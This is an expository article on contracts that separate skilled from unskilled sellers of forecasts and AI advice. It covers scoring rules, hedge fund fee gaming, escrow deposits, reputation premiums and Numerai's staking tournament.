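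No contract can attract skilled sellers and deter every unskilled one. Any belief a skilled seller might hold, before or after its research, could also be held by some unskilled seller. To deter all unskilled sellers, a contract would therefore have to make a seller expect to lose money under every possible belief. A skilled seller would then expect to lose money whatever its research revealed, in addition to the cost of the research.

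Even the partial result requires the buyer to know something about research costs. The study in the example cuts the chance of a penalty by 12.5 percentage points, so the penalty must be more than eight times what the study costs. This contract fails if the seller's liability is capped below that amount. If research might cost any amount, no single contract works, because a skilled seller would skip the research above some cost, and Olszewski and Sandroni's result would apply again.

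A contract can still turn away an unskilled seller that is able to do some research, as long as that seller learns much less than the skilled one. If a quick search could cut the unskilled seller's chance of a penalty from 50% to 45%, the buyer would need a penalty of more than 13 times the cost of the skilled seller's study.

Whitmeyer and Zhang write about experts in general, but their idea of skill seems to fit AI advisers that search for information and run analyses. Two such systems asked about a particular container may both start from the 30% average. The better one then finds the port's berth schedule and works out what it implies. A model trained on a carrier's private records is closer to the older idea of skill, because it acquires much of its knowledge before anyone asks the question.

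If the inference is right, the relevant skill is a system's ability to find out more than everyone else can. The quick search in the last example is a realistic assumption for AI advice, because any unskilled seller can put the importer's question to a cheap general-purpose model.

Overconfident sellers are harder to turn away. Whitmeyer and Zhang's unskilled seller knows that it cannot learn anything. But an AI company that wrongly thinks its research works will sign any contract a skilled company would sign, because sellers decide based on what they believe about themselves. Braverman and Oshri's auction, in which skill means cheaper research, avoids the problem of baseless hunches by assuming that all the experts start from the same belief.

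Sometimes research turns up evidence that the buyer can check, such as a port authority's notice that a berth has closed. In the model in *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026), the buyer does best to pay only for such evidence and nothing for the seller's initial opinion. A seller who finds nothing earns nothing, so the buyer has little reason to keep unskilled sellers out. When searching is cheap, the buyer should reward evidence for either answer equally. When it is expensive, the buyer should reward evidence for only one answer, even if the buyer cares equally about both. Sellers who already lean towards the unrewarded answer can then no longer earn easy rewards by confirming it, but sellers who lean towards the rewarded answer still can. Zou assumes that nobody can forge the evidence, and a buyer of an AI system's findings would have to check that this holds.

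### Using a second seller

The minimax argument fails if a rival might know the truth. With only one seller, Nature gains nothing by choosing at random between probabilities of 0% and 60%, because an even chance of each amounts to a probability of 30%, and a seller who says 30% is then correct. But a rival who knows which probability Nature chose will outscore that seller either way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the earlier impossibility results to this difference.

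Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, turn the idea into a contract that needs only one outcome. Each seller receives its own quadratic score, minus the rival's score, plus a small bonus. A seller who states the true probability can always expect at least the bonus, since no rival can expect a better score. An unskilled seller fares worse if it faces an informed rival. Suppose it thinks the true chance of delay is either 0% or 60%. With a unit of $1 and a bonus of 5 cents, its safest report is 30%, which scores 9 cents less on average than an informed rival's report, so the seller loses 4 cents on average after the bonus. Choosing between 0% and 60% by coin toss would lose it 13 cents on average.

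In this example, the bonus must stay below 9 cents, a quarter of the squared distance between the two probabilities. Barreras and Riascos set it at half the squared distance, or 18 cents, which is too much because a seller who says 30% can then expect at least 9 cents against any rival. They suggest setting the bonus by asking each seller which probabilities it finds plausible, but an unskilled seller could exaggerate the range to get a larger bonus.

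The contract also relies on the unskilled seller assuming the worst about its rival. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival is equally ignorant and will also say 30%, it expects to lose 4 cents half the time and gain 5 cents the other half, so it signs. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that uninformed experts who give identical forecasts can always collect the bonus. Two companies that resell the same AI model may give nearly identical answers without agreeing to, so an importer who uses this contract should pick sellers whose systems have as little in common as possible.

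### Making unskilled sellers harmless

A buyer can tolerate an unskilled seller whose advice does no damage. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya designed a test for a decision maker who already has a theory of how events unfold and hears a new one. A true theory is guaranteed to pass, while a false one passes only if replacing the old theory with it would do no substantial harm. The test may be too cautious for a group, since Echenique and Shmaya found cases in which decision makers with different initial theories collectively reject most new ones, true or false.

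*At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) showed that a payment rule can have a similar effect after a single outcome. The buyer pays a fixed fee plus the baseline payment described earlier, using its own forecast as the baseline. Suppose the importer's forecast is 30%, the fee is $10 and the unit is $100. A seller who repeats the 30% receives $10 whatever happens. The table shows what a seller who says 60% can expect.

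| True chance of a late arrival | Expected pay for saying 60% |
|---|---|
| 60% | $19 |
| 30% | $1 |
| 0% | −$17 |

A skilled seller who knows the chance is 60% reports 60% and earns $19. An unskilled seller who judges each report by its worst case repeats the importer's own estimate of 30% and takes the $10. The importer wastes $10, but the unskilled seller doesn't mislead it into ordering a backup.

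Joshua Teitelbaum reviewed the paper for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, and considered the focus on the worst case perhaps its strongest assumption. He compares it to extreme risk aversion, though he thinks it makes sense for someone who must announce a probability in complete ignorance. Olszewski and Sandroni found that even the most timid unskilled seller would sign, so their result also covers bolder ones. But the assumption limits Sandroni's contract, which makes the timid seller harmless but guarantees nothing about a bold one. For example, a company that trusts a bad AI model and cares about its average pay will state 60% whenever the model outputs 60%.

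Olszewski and Peski propose a contract that protects the buyer without assuming anything about how an unskilled seller thinks. The seller first chooses a grace period during which the buyer cannot dismiss it. After that, the buyer dismisses the seller as soon as the average benefit of its advice since the start falls below what the seller could earn elsewhere. Until the dismissal, the buyer pays the seller what it could earn elsewhere, plus a small share of any further benefit. The grace period protects a skilled seller from an early run of bad luck, and the share gives it a reason to be honest.

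Suppose the forecaster could earn $20 per shipment elsewhere, and its share is 0.4%. If its advice saves the importer $900 per shipment, it receives about $23.50 and the importer keeps the other $876. An unskilled forecaster that warns about every shipment in a ten-shipment grace period costs the importer about $10,000 before the importer can dismiss it. That comes to $200 per shipment for an importer with 50 shipments and $2 for one with 5,000.

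The unskilled forecaster could also ask for a grace period of 500 shipments and cost the importer $500,000. Olszewski and Peski's main result therefore assumes that buyers and sellers are infinitely patient, so any temporary loss is negligible to them. Such a buyer does almost as well with a skilled seller as it would if the seller had no private interests. With an unskilled seller, the buyer does at most slightly worse than it would with no adviser.

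Olszewski and Peski prove that, for a buyer with any fixed degree of impatience, no set of contracts comes arbitrarily close to both attracting skilled sellers and turning unskilled ones away. Very patient buyers can still get close if they can rehire a seller after dismissing it, but not if dismissal is permanent. Dismissal tends to be permanent when the seller must build something specific to the client, such as a dedicated team, and loses it when the work stops. An importer can switch off an AI service for a season and switch it back on in minutes, though the importer would need to know that the service still ran on the same system.

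## Does paying only for good results keep out unskilled sellers?

A seller may offer a much simpler contract than any of these, in which the buyer pays only if the result is good. An unskilled seller that loses nothing if its advice fails can make this offer too, and may earn more from it than a skilled one. The offer therefore doesn't show that a seller is skilled, though it sounds like a sign of confidence because a seller who doubted its own advice would expect to earn nothing.

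Reducing the charge for false alarms, as in the earlier example, encourages sellers to warn about every shipment, and a no-result, no-fee contract removes that charge. If the importer pays $1,000 for each correct warning, the skilled forecaster who flags 30 of 100 shipments, 21 of them correctly, earns $21,000, but a seller who knows nothing can flag all 100, get 30 correct and earn $30,000.

A fee paid only for good results works like a call option, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a later date. The option's holder gains if the asset ends up worth more than that price, and otherwise lets the option lapse. Traders pay for this one-sided bet, but the seller gets it for free.

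Options are worth more when results vary more, so the seller gains from risk. Suppose a fund manager receives 20% of any profit on $100 million. If the fund is equally likely to gain or lose 5%, the fee averages $500,000. If it is equally likely to gain or lose 20%, the fee averages $2 million, although the investors' average profit before fees is zero in both cases.

### A fund that sells bets on a rare event

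*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a fictional manager with no skill, Oz, who starts a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund, with $100 million. He promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least 10 percentage points. He charges the customary "two and twenty", which is 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the bonds'.

Oz starts with $100 million and sells options on an event with a 10% chance of happening that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so it sells for $100,000. He keeps all the money in government bonds so that he can always pay what he owes. If he sells c options, he holds 100 + 0.1c million dollars and may owe c million, so he can sell about 111.

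In nine years out of ten, the event does not happen, Oz owes nothing, and the fund grows to $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%, or 11.2% after fees. If the event does happen, he pays out $111 million, and his investors keep about $4.5 million of interest. Oz can close the fund and open another under a new name the next year.

The chance of five years without a crash is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even allowing for crashes, Oz can expect more than $19 million in fees over those five years. His investors' average return before fees is about what the bonds would have paid them.

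Real managers would use something less obvious. Foster and Young cite work by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik, who found that the returns of many hedge funds resemble those from selling insurance against a fall in the stock market. This does not prove that the managers sought such returns to collect fees.

### How long a faked record lasts

An unskilled manager can fake any series of good returns this way. Suppose the aim is to multiply the fund by x in one year relative to a benchmark, so that x = 1.03 means beating it by 3%. The manager sells options that each pay $1 if an event with probability 1 − 1/x happens, at their fair price of 1 − 1/x dollars. A fund of w dollars can cover c options if

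w + c(1 − 1/x) = c, which gives c = xw.

With probability 1/x the manager owes nothing and the fund holds xw dollars, exactly as planned. Otherwise it loses everything. Over T years, the chance of producing the whole series is

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T),

or one divided by the total excess growth. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years means total excess growth of 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34, so a fake has a 74% chance of lasting that long. Foster and Young give the chances for other targets:

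| Faked excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Daily reports would not help investors, because the manager can fake the smaller daily gains with the same overall chance of success. Under any contract without penalties, someone who fakes 3% a year for ten years can expect at least 74% of the fees that a manager with real skill would earn for the same returns.

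An unskilled fund, one that does no better than the market on average, has at most a 1/X chance of finishing X times ahead of the market. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) uses this limit to test for skill, and the test remains valid even if a fund hides its risks. To keep an unskilled fund's chance of passing to 5%, the basic version requires a fund to finish 20 times ahead of the market, which takes about 101 years if it beats the market by 3% a year.

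A version of the test that also considers how the fund would have done with borrowed money is more sensitive. It puts the chance that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, could have achieved its record without really beating the market at about one in 1,000. But for someone who picked Berkshire as the best of 500 stocks, the Bonferroni correction raises that chance to 47.5%.

### Delayed pay, stakes and penalties

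Investors could try to keep unskilled managers out by paying only at the end. Suppose the fee is 20% of the fund's lead over its benchmark after ten years, and the benchmark doubles in that time. A manager who fakes an extra 3% a year on $100 million has a 74% chance of earning $13.8 million and otherwise earns nothing.

Delaying a bonus can even increase it. *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) describes a trader who beats the market by 5% a year by accepting a 5% risk of ruin each year. If he avoids ruin for five years, yearly bonuses would each pay him about 1% of the fund, while a single bonus at the end would pay him 5.6% because the gains compound.

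Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that delayed bonuses and clawbacks, which let investors reclaim past bonuses, will not stop unskilled managers from gaming their fees unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* finds more promise in delayed pay, because a long-term contract can deter hidden risk-taking if the payment dates depend on cumulative performance. However, this result is about stopping talented managers from gambling, which is a different problem from keeping out untalented ones.

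Investors could also make the manager put his own money into the fund. If Oz owned a tenth of it, he would lose most of his $10 million in a crash. But because his options sell at a fair price, that money earns about as much on average in the fund as it would in bonds, and he still collects fees from everyone else. A cautious manager would dislike the risk, but might be able to cancel it with bets outside the fund.

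Penalties look more promising. Suppose the manager puts δ dollars in escrow for each dollar in the fund. Neither side can touch this money until the contract ends, and the manager forfeits it if the fund crashes. Let X be the total excess growth and φ the fee for achieving it, also per dollar in the fund.

A skilled manager gets the escrow back, but could have earned an extra δ(X − 1) by trading with that money. The skilled manager's participation constraint is therefore

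φ > δ(X − 1).

An unskilled manager earns the fee with probability 1/X and loses the escrow with probability 1 − 1/X, so signing is worthwhile if

φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X).

Multiplying both sides by X gives φ > δ(X − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. So any penalty that deters an unskilled manager who does not mind risk also deters the skilled one.

With a $100 million fund, $10 million in escrow and a target return of 3% a year for ten years, the skilled and unskilled managers both sign if the fee is above $3.44 million, and neither signs if it is below. The skilled manager gives up $3.44 million of trading profits by keeping the $10 million in escrow. The unskilled manager has a 74% chance of earning the fee and a 26% chance of losing the $10 million, and so breaks even on average when the fee is $3.44 million.

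### Making managers compete for deposits

Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, avoid this result by making two managers compete. Each puts down a deposit, and the manager with the higher return receives part of the other's deposit. On average, the transfer compensates the skilled manager for the profit the deposit could have earned elsewhere.

In one example, a skilled manager always earns 5%, while an unskilled one fakes a 5% return by risking the whole fund. Each manages $100 million and charges 0.5% of the fund's final value. To attract only the skilled manager, the required deposit must be between $20 million and $21 million. At $20.5 million, the skilled manager expects to gain $12,500 by taking part, and the unskilled one expects to lose $12,500.

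An investor who had to guess the managers' abilities could easily miss such a narrow range, though Lagziel and Lehrer suggest finding the right deposit by auction. The method can also fail if a manager might more than double the money in one period. If both managers were unskilled, both would sign, since neither would expect to lose deposit money to the other. Lagziel and Lehrer say they are showing what could be done rather than what should be done.

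### What carries over to other advice

Two parts of Foster and Young's argument depend on financial markets. Oz can fake almost any return because he can sell a bet on almost any event at a fair price. Penalties also deter skilled managers, because the money they hold in escrow could otherwise grow as fast as the fund. A company that is good at predicting late shipments cannot use that skill to make its escrow money grow, so a bond has a better chance of separating skilled from unskilled sellers of such advice.

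The free option can arise outside financial markets. An AI adviser that is usually right but occasionally disastrous can create the same kind of hidden risk as Oz just by cutting costs.

Suppose an AI adviser checks an importer's shipments for goods that would break trade sanctions. Without thorough checks, one prohibited shipment in every 1,000 shipments gets through and costs the importer $500,000. Thorough checks would prevent this, so they are worth $500 per shipment to the importer. They cost the seller $10 per shipment, and the importer pays the seller $20 for each shipment that causes no trouble.

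A careful seller makes $10 per shipment. A seller that approves everything without checking makes $19.98 on average, and the importer is unlikely to notice soon. With 50 shipments a year, the importer has a 95% chance of a year without trouble and a 61% chance of a decade without any. The seller may not realise what it is doing either, if its cheap model handles ordinary goods well and nobody has tested it on unusual ones.

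Raising the fee is an expensive way to encourage care. The checks cost the seller $10 and raise its chance of being paid by only 0.1 percentage points, so the seller gains from making them only if the fee is at least $10 ÷ 0.001 = $10,000 per shipment. That is 20 times what the checks are worth to the importer.

Noe and Young compare a scientist with a bank's risk manager to show when paying for results works. Effort costs each of them £10,000. The scientist's effort creates a 1% chance of an invention worth £1 billion, and the risk manager's effort removes a 1% chance that a £1 billion bank will collapse. A £1 million bonus for success is just enough to motivate either one. The scientist earns it one time in a hundred, so it costs £10,000 on average, but a diligent risk manager earns it every time. If the manager is as cautious as people typically are in experiments, the payment falls to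 about £330,000, still 33 times the cost of the effort.

A no-result, no-fee contract therefore suits an AI adviser that looks for rare successes, such as flaws in the buyer's software. A seller that cannot find any earns nothing, as long as the buyer can easily reject false reports. An importer whose adviser guards against rare failures would do better to ask for evidence of the checks on each shipment, much as Foster and Young want investors to see a fund's positions.

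### The case for sharing results

Sharing losses as well as profits removes the reward for taking risks. If a manager receives 20% of profits and pays 20% of losses, a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 20% earns the manager nothing on average. Some investment funds charge a version of this called a fulcrum fee. *Carrot and Stick* explains that this fee rises when the fund beats its benchmark and falls in proportion when it does worse.

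*Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, makes a more general case for sharing. In its model, the buyer does not know what the sellers could find out or what it would cost them. The buyer's regret is the difference between what it earns under the contract and what it could have earned by choosing which research to do and paying only the cost of that research. With one seller, the contract with the smallest worst-case regret gives the seller half of any profit or loss from following its advice.

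To see why, suppose good advice is worth $900 per shipment and the seller's share of that is α. If the research costs nothing, the importer pays 900α dollars more than it needed to. If the research costs slightly more than 900α dollars, the seller does not do it, and the importer misses out on almost 900 − 900α dollars. A larger share makes the first loss bigger and the second smaller. At a share of one half, both are about $450.

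With n sellers, each should receive 1/(n + 1) of the profit, which leaves the buyer the same share. Regret can then be as high as n/(n + 1) of the value of the best advice, before research costs. That is two-thirds with two sellers and ten-elevenths with ten. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every other contract allows higher regret in the worst case. With several sellers, this limit on regret also depends on their settling on a good outcome, since each might do nothing if it expects the others to do nothing.

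A buyer who knows more about the sellers can do better. If research costs two sellers the same, and each piece is either essential or redundant, giving one seller 40% and the other 20% cuts the worst-case regret from 67% to 60%, even though the buyer has no reason to think one is better than the other.

Equal sharing halves the payments in the importer's earlier contract, so the seller earns $3,000 for a correct warning and pays $2,000 for a false alarm. A seller who knows only the 30% average would lose $500 per shipment by warning about everything, and would do no harm by never warning. The contract requires a seller that can pay for its mistakes, and Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that it cannot be used with sellers who have limited liability.

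For traders, sharing losses does not solve the problem Foster and Young found. A manager who takes 20% of the gains and losses on $100 million needs $20 million in escrow to cover a total loss. A skilled manager could make just as much by trading only that $20 million, and an unskilled one breaks even on average, so neither has a reason to sign or refuse.

### What performance fees have done in practice

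Performance fees seem to encourage risk in ordinary investment funds, but only slightly. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026) studied 18,583 share funds based in Europe between 2000 and 2010. Of these, 1,573 charged a performance fee when they beat a target and gave nothing back when they missed it. For about three-quarters of them, the target was a risky benchmark, such as a stock index.

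For each extra dollar of return, the average fund with a risky benchmark could expect 8.5 cents in performance fees at the next payment date. It could also expect about 20 cents in later fees, partly because good results attract new investors. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino then measured how the risk from bets that departed from the benchmark changed when the immediate incentive was stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of how much funds typically differ. That risk rose by 0.065 standard deviations where later fees mattered least, but by only 0.005 where they mattered most.

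Stronger incentives did not clearly improve returns. Among funds with risky benchmarks, the more skilled managers tended to earn higher base fees, so performance fees do not appear to be the main reward for skill. The study may understate the risks managers took because it measures risk by how much returns varied over the previous three years, and a fund like Oz's looks safe by that measure until it crashes.

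*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) examined the long-run results of hedge fund performance fees. According to a summary by CAIA, an association for investment professionals, these fees came to about 50% of profits across some 6,000 funds between 1995 and 2016, although the typical contract set them at about 20%.

Investors pay performance fees on funds that make money and get no refund from funds that lose it. Many contracts include a high-water mark, a rule that a fund must make up its past losses before charging another performance fee. But a manager can escape the rule by closing the fund. In CAIA's example, a fund turns $100 into $80 and closes, and the investor moves the $80 to a second fund, which gains 25%. The second manager takes $4 of the $20 gain, so the investor has paid a performance fee despite ending up with $96, less than the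 original $100. An importer who drops one AI adviser after a costly mistake and hires another on the same no-result, no-fee terms can lose money in the same way.

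## When does a reputation bond separate skilled sellers from unskilled ones?

A seller on no-result, no-fee terms risks only its fee. With a reputation bond, the seller also loses money or future business if its advice proves bad. Skilled sellers expect to lose their bonds less often, so a bond of the right size can deter unskilled sellers without deterring skilled ones.

### How large a deposit should be

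Suppose a forecasting company charges the importer a fee of F a year and puts down a deposit of B, which it forfeits if that year's forecasts fail an agreed test. If q is its chance of failing and r is the yearly cost of tying up money, the company expects to lose qB through failure and rB in forgone earnings. A company that does not mind risk therefore accepts if

F ≥ (q + r)B.

If the fee is $10,000 and r is 5%, a skilled company that fails 10% of the time accepts any deposit up to $10,000 ÷ 0.15, or about $67,000. An unskilled company that fails 40% of the time accepts only up to $10,000 ÷ 0.45, or about $22,000. Any deposit between these amounts separates the two, but the range depends on the fee, r and the companies' failure rates.

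| Situation | Unskilled company accepts up to | Skilled company accepts up to |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $22,200 | $66,700 |
| Skilled company could earn 35% on its money | $22,200 | $22,200 |
| Both companies could earn 35% | $13,300 | $22,200 |
| Unskilled company fails only 15% of the time | $50,000 | $66,700 |
| Skilled company spends $6,000 a year on research | $22,200 | $26,700 |

In the second row the range disappears, because the skilled company could earn more by using its money elsewhere, and this exactly offsets the advantage of its lower failure rate. The fund managers in Foster and Young's escrow result are in the same situation. A high cost of capital interferes less with separation when it is the same for all sellers.

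The last row is probably the most realistic, since good forecasts cost money to make. It leaves a narrow range of deposits that work, and none if the fee falls to $9,000. A deposit in that range also discourages the skilled company from switching to a cheap model after signing. Switching would save $6,000 but raise the chance of failure by 30 percentage points, which adds more than $6,000 to the company's expected loss whenever the deposit is above $20,000.

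To choose the deposit, the importer has to know roughly how often each kind of company fails, what research costs and what else the companies could do with their money. If skilled companies spend $6,000 on research and unskilled ones fail only 15% of the time, no deposit separates them at this fee. An overconfident company will still sign, as with other screening contracts, but the importer recovers some money if it keeps forfeited deposits. A company that fails 40% of the time forfeits an average of $10,000 a year on a $25,000 deposit, which equals its fee.

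A stricter test makes the deposit work better but takes longer. A customer with 50 questions a year would need about three years to run the 153-question test described earlier, and the deposit would be tied up throughout.

### Future business as the bond

A seller with loyal customers already has something to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that this is enough to keep a seller honest only if the price is far enough above cost that a cheat would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating.

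Let p be the yearly price, c the cost of good advice and c₀ the cost of bad advice. A seller that cheats for a year saves c − c₀. If its customers find out at the end of the year and never return, it loses a profit of p − c in every later year, which is worth (p − c)/r today. Honesty pays if

(p − c)/r ≥ c − c₀, which means p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

If good forecasts cost $6,000, bad ones cost nothing and r is 5%, the premium over cost only needs to be $300 a year. Carl Shapiro derived the same formula in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). In his model, the premium repays sellers for the losses they make at the start, when buyers do not yet trust them and pay only what poor quality is worth.

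The premium must be larger when customers are slow to notice poor advice. If they take k years, the seller saves c − c₀ each year, and the premium becomes (c − c₀) × [(1 + r)ᵏ − 1]. This is about $950 if they take three years and $3,800 if they take ten. If customers never find out, as with a legal opinion that nobody tests, no premium is large enough.

Luck raises the premium too, because customers who leave after a bad year will sometimes leave an honest seller. Let q₁ be the chance of a bad year for an honest seller and q₂ the chance for a cheat. The honest seller's future business is then worth (p − c)/(r + q₁), and a year of cheating adds q₂ − q₁ to the chance of losing it. The smallest premium that keeps the seller honest is

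p − c = (c − c₀) × (r + q₁)/(q₂ − q₁).

With failure rates of 10% and 40%, the premium is $3,000, ten times what it would be if luck played no part. The price is then $9,000, which is also the lowest fee at which a deposit could work. At that price the seller's future business is worth $20,000, and losing it deters cheating as much as losing a $20,000 deposit would.

AI companies may have less future business to lose than their current sales suggest, because a rival could make their service obsolete. If the chance of that is 10% each year, the premium has to rise from $3,000 to about $5,300. If the chance is 30%, the premium has to rise to $12,000, twice the cost of the research it is meant to protect.

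A high price also attracts sellers who never intend to do any research. At $10,000 a year, a seller that spends nothing can expect to collect about $23,300 before its customers leave, while an honest seller can expect a profit of $28,000. An unrecoverable start-up cost between these two amounts would keep out only the dishonest sellers. Klein and Leffler explain advertising and other firm-specific investments this way. An AI company's computing power is weaker evidence of commitment, because the company can stop renting it or, if it owns it, usually sell it.

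### How concern for reputation distorts forecasts

A seller that depends on its reputation has a reason to look skilled, which is not quite the same as a reason to report what it believes. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analysed the difference in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

Suppose ships on a route are usually 4 days late, and a forecaster's private evidence points to 10 days. The forecaster gives the two figures equal weight and expects 7. If it says 7, a client who trusts it will work out that its evidence pointed to 10, and will think the evidence was poor if the ship is 7 days late. If it says 5.5, the client will infer that the evidence pointed to 7, which is the outcome the forecaster expects. The forecaster therefore reports a figure closer to the usual 4 days than the one it believes.

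Clients who understand this will correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then become imprecise instead of biased, so the forecaster might say only that the delay will be longer than usual. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another. A company trying to top a public leaderboard and a company protecting an established name may therefore distort the same forecast in opposite directions.

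Reputation also affects when forecasters speak. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who may be an expert or a quack. An expert may learn the answer to a yes-or-no question at some point before it becomes public, while a quack can only guess. The analyst can make one prediction, at a time it chooses, or stay silent.

The table covers their two-period case. Clients initially think the analyst is equally likely to be an expert or a quack. An expert has a 50% chance of learning the answer in the first period and, failing that, a 50% chance in the second. The analyst's rewards grow with the square of the odds that it is an expert.

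| What the analyst does | Clients' belief that it is an expert, before the outcome | Belief if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts in the first period | 49% | 66% |
| Predicts in the second period | 47% | 64% |
| Stays silent | 51% after the first period | No prediction (56% at the end) |

An early correct prediction has to earn more credit than a late one, or experts would wait. Quacks must also gain something from waiting, or they would all guess at once. They gain the better reputation that comes with silence. A wrong prediction proves that the analyst is a quack. So every prediction lowers the analyst's reputation at first, and the analyst makes it in the hope of a large reward later.

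Smirnov and Starkov point out that studies of company earnings forecasts also find early predictions more informative. But their own result holds only if a very good reputation is worth disproportionately more than a fairly good one. Otherwise, all analysts who make predictions do so on the same date.

A buyer can set the date of a prediction so that the seller cannot choose its timing. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) studied how best to decide whether to hire a forecaster after watching it follow one event, such as an election. Under the best rule that does not involve chance, the buyer requests a single prediction at a well-chosen time and hires the forecaster if the prediction is right. The buyer ignores any other reports because, although a steady series might suggest good information, a bad forecaster can fake steadiness by repeating itself.

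For example, suppose each new piece of evidence points the right way 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% of the time for a bad one, and each forecaster predicts whatever most of its evidence favours. After one piece, the good forecaster is 20 percentage points more likely to be right. The best time to ask for a prediction is after five pieces, when the gap is largest, at 26 points: the good forecaster is right 94% of the time and the bad one 68%. After 101 pieces, both are almost always right, and the gap is only about 2 points.

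Deb and colleagues consider a single event with two possible outcomes and rule out payments, whereas the importer has many shipments and can pay by results. Their reasoning still suggests judging a shipping forecast by what the company said well before arrival, because by the last day anyone with a ship-tracking website may know the outcome.

### Staking on forecasts at Numerai

Numerai, a hedge fund founded in 2015, runs a tournament in which outsiders can back their stock market predictions with deposits. It gives participants data that hides which company each row describes, and they send back a numerical prediction for each stock. The fund combines these predictions into a "Meta Model" and trades on it. Numerai's *Staking* explains that participants can stake NMR, the company's own cryptocurrency, on their predictions. Numerai also scores unstaked predictions but gives them no weight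 in the Meta Model.

Each round of predictions has its own stake, which stays locked while Numerai scores the predictions over 60 days. Because up to 64 rounds overlap, a participant who wants to stake 1 NMR on every round has to commit 64 NMR. For rounds from 6 November 2026, the return on a stake is

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC,

with a maximum of +200% and a minimum of −100%. Roughly speaking, NCORR measures how well the predictions matched what the stocks later did, and NMMC measures how much they added to the Meta Model. Scores of 0.01 and 0.002 give a return of 8% + 6.4% = 14.4%, so a stake of 10 NMR earns 1.44 NMR. If both scores are negative by the same amounts, the participant loses 1.44 NMR, which Numerai "burns" by sending it to an address that nobody can use. Participants who keep staking the same model can set such losses against its later gains before the burn takes place.

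This design avoids two of the difficulties with deposits. Numerai does not have to guess anyone's failure rate, because participants choose their own stakes, and someone whose scores average zero gains nothing by locking up money. Foster and Young's objection is also much weaker here. According to Numerai's *FAQ*, participants cannot trade on the tournament predictions themselves because the data hides the names of the stocks. Skill at the tournament therefore does not give them a better use for their NMR elsewhere.

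The new limits on returns bring back a little of the free option described earlier. Until November, Numerai capped both gains and losses at 100%. Now a participant with no skill whose formula gives +150% or −150% with equal probability gains 150% or loses 100%, an average gain of 25%. This helps only participants whose scores are often that extreme.

Evidence on how well the stakes identify skill is mixed. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reported on 2 December 2026 that the fund managed more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier. Numerai reports a 2024 return of 25.45% after fees, its best ever. But according to its FAQ, the company does not disclose the fund's performance, so a good year it chose to publicise is weak evidence. The fund's returns also depend on its data, risk controls and trading, so they cannot show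 how much the staking contributed.

The participants' own figures are less favorable. In *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath*, an undated discussion on the company's forum, one participant calculated that 15 accounts controlled half of the Meta Model. Seven of them, with about 240,000 NMR staked in total, had a negative score at the time on Numerai's measure of contribution to the fund. The other eight had staked about 170,000 NMR. By that measure, nearly 60% of the NMR staked by the 15 accounts backed harmful predictions.

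One explanation is that a large stake can reflect wealth as much as confidence. Participants in the thread pointed out that an institution may have 100 times more money to stake than a gifted individual without having a model even ten times better. Another participant replied that the two largest stakers were funds investing their clients' money, and that these funds would have to stop if they kept losing. Even if so, their bad predictions would influence the Meta Model until then.

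Giving large stakes less weight per token would let sellers gain weight by splitting their stakes across accounts. If Numerai weighted predictions by the square root of the stake, 100 NMR in one account would have a weight of 10, but the same 100 NMR spread evenly over 100 accounts would have a total weight of 100. Computer scientists call this use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Numerai's weights are proportional to the stakes, so splitting a stake doesn't change its total weight.

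Copying free predictions has not been reliably profitable. Numerai publishes the forecasts of its own benchmark models, which anyone can submit and stake on. Its *BENCHMARK_MODELS* page lists one-year returns between −2.3% and −16% for eight of these models. However, one bad year for a group of similar models does not show that copying is never profitable.

Skilled participants can lose money too, because they stake NMR, Numerai's volatile currency. *Why I quit Numerai* (2023) is by a participant who withdrew more than $20,000 of lifetime winnings that January. It reports that the participant's model kept earning NMR, but that since mid-2022 the price of NMR had been falling faster than the stake grew. Numerai says it uses its own currency because it cannot burn dollars. An expected fall in the currency's price adds to r in the deposit formula for everyone, so it narrows the range of deposits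 that separate skilled sellers from unskilled ones.

### New names and new models

Future business works as a bond only if the seller cannot easily replace it. Suppose a company has $20,000 of future profits to lose but can relaunch under a new name and win equally good customers for $500. Being caught then costs it only $500. A cash deposit does not have this weakness, because the company loses the deposit even if it changes its name.

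Customers can protect themselves by treating every newcomer with suspicion. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that this can sustain a good deal of cooperation, but all newcomers, including honest ones, have to accept poor treatment at first. A new AI company with a good system may prefer to put down a deposit instead, if it can afford one.

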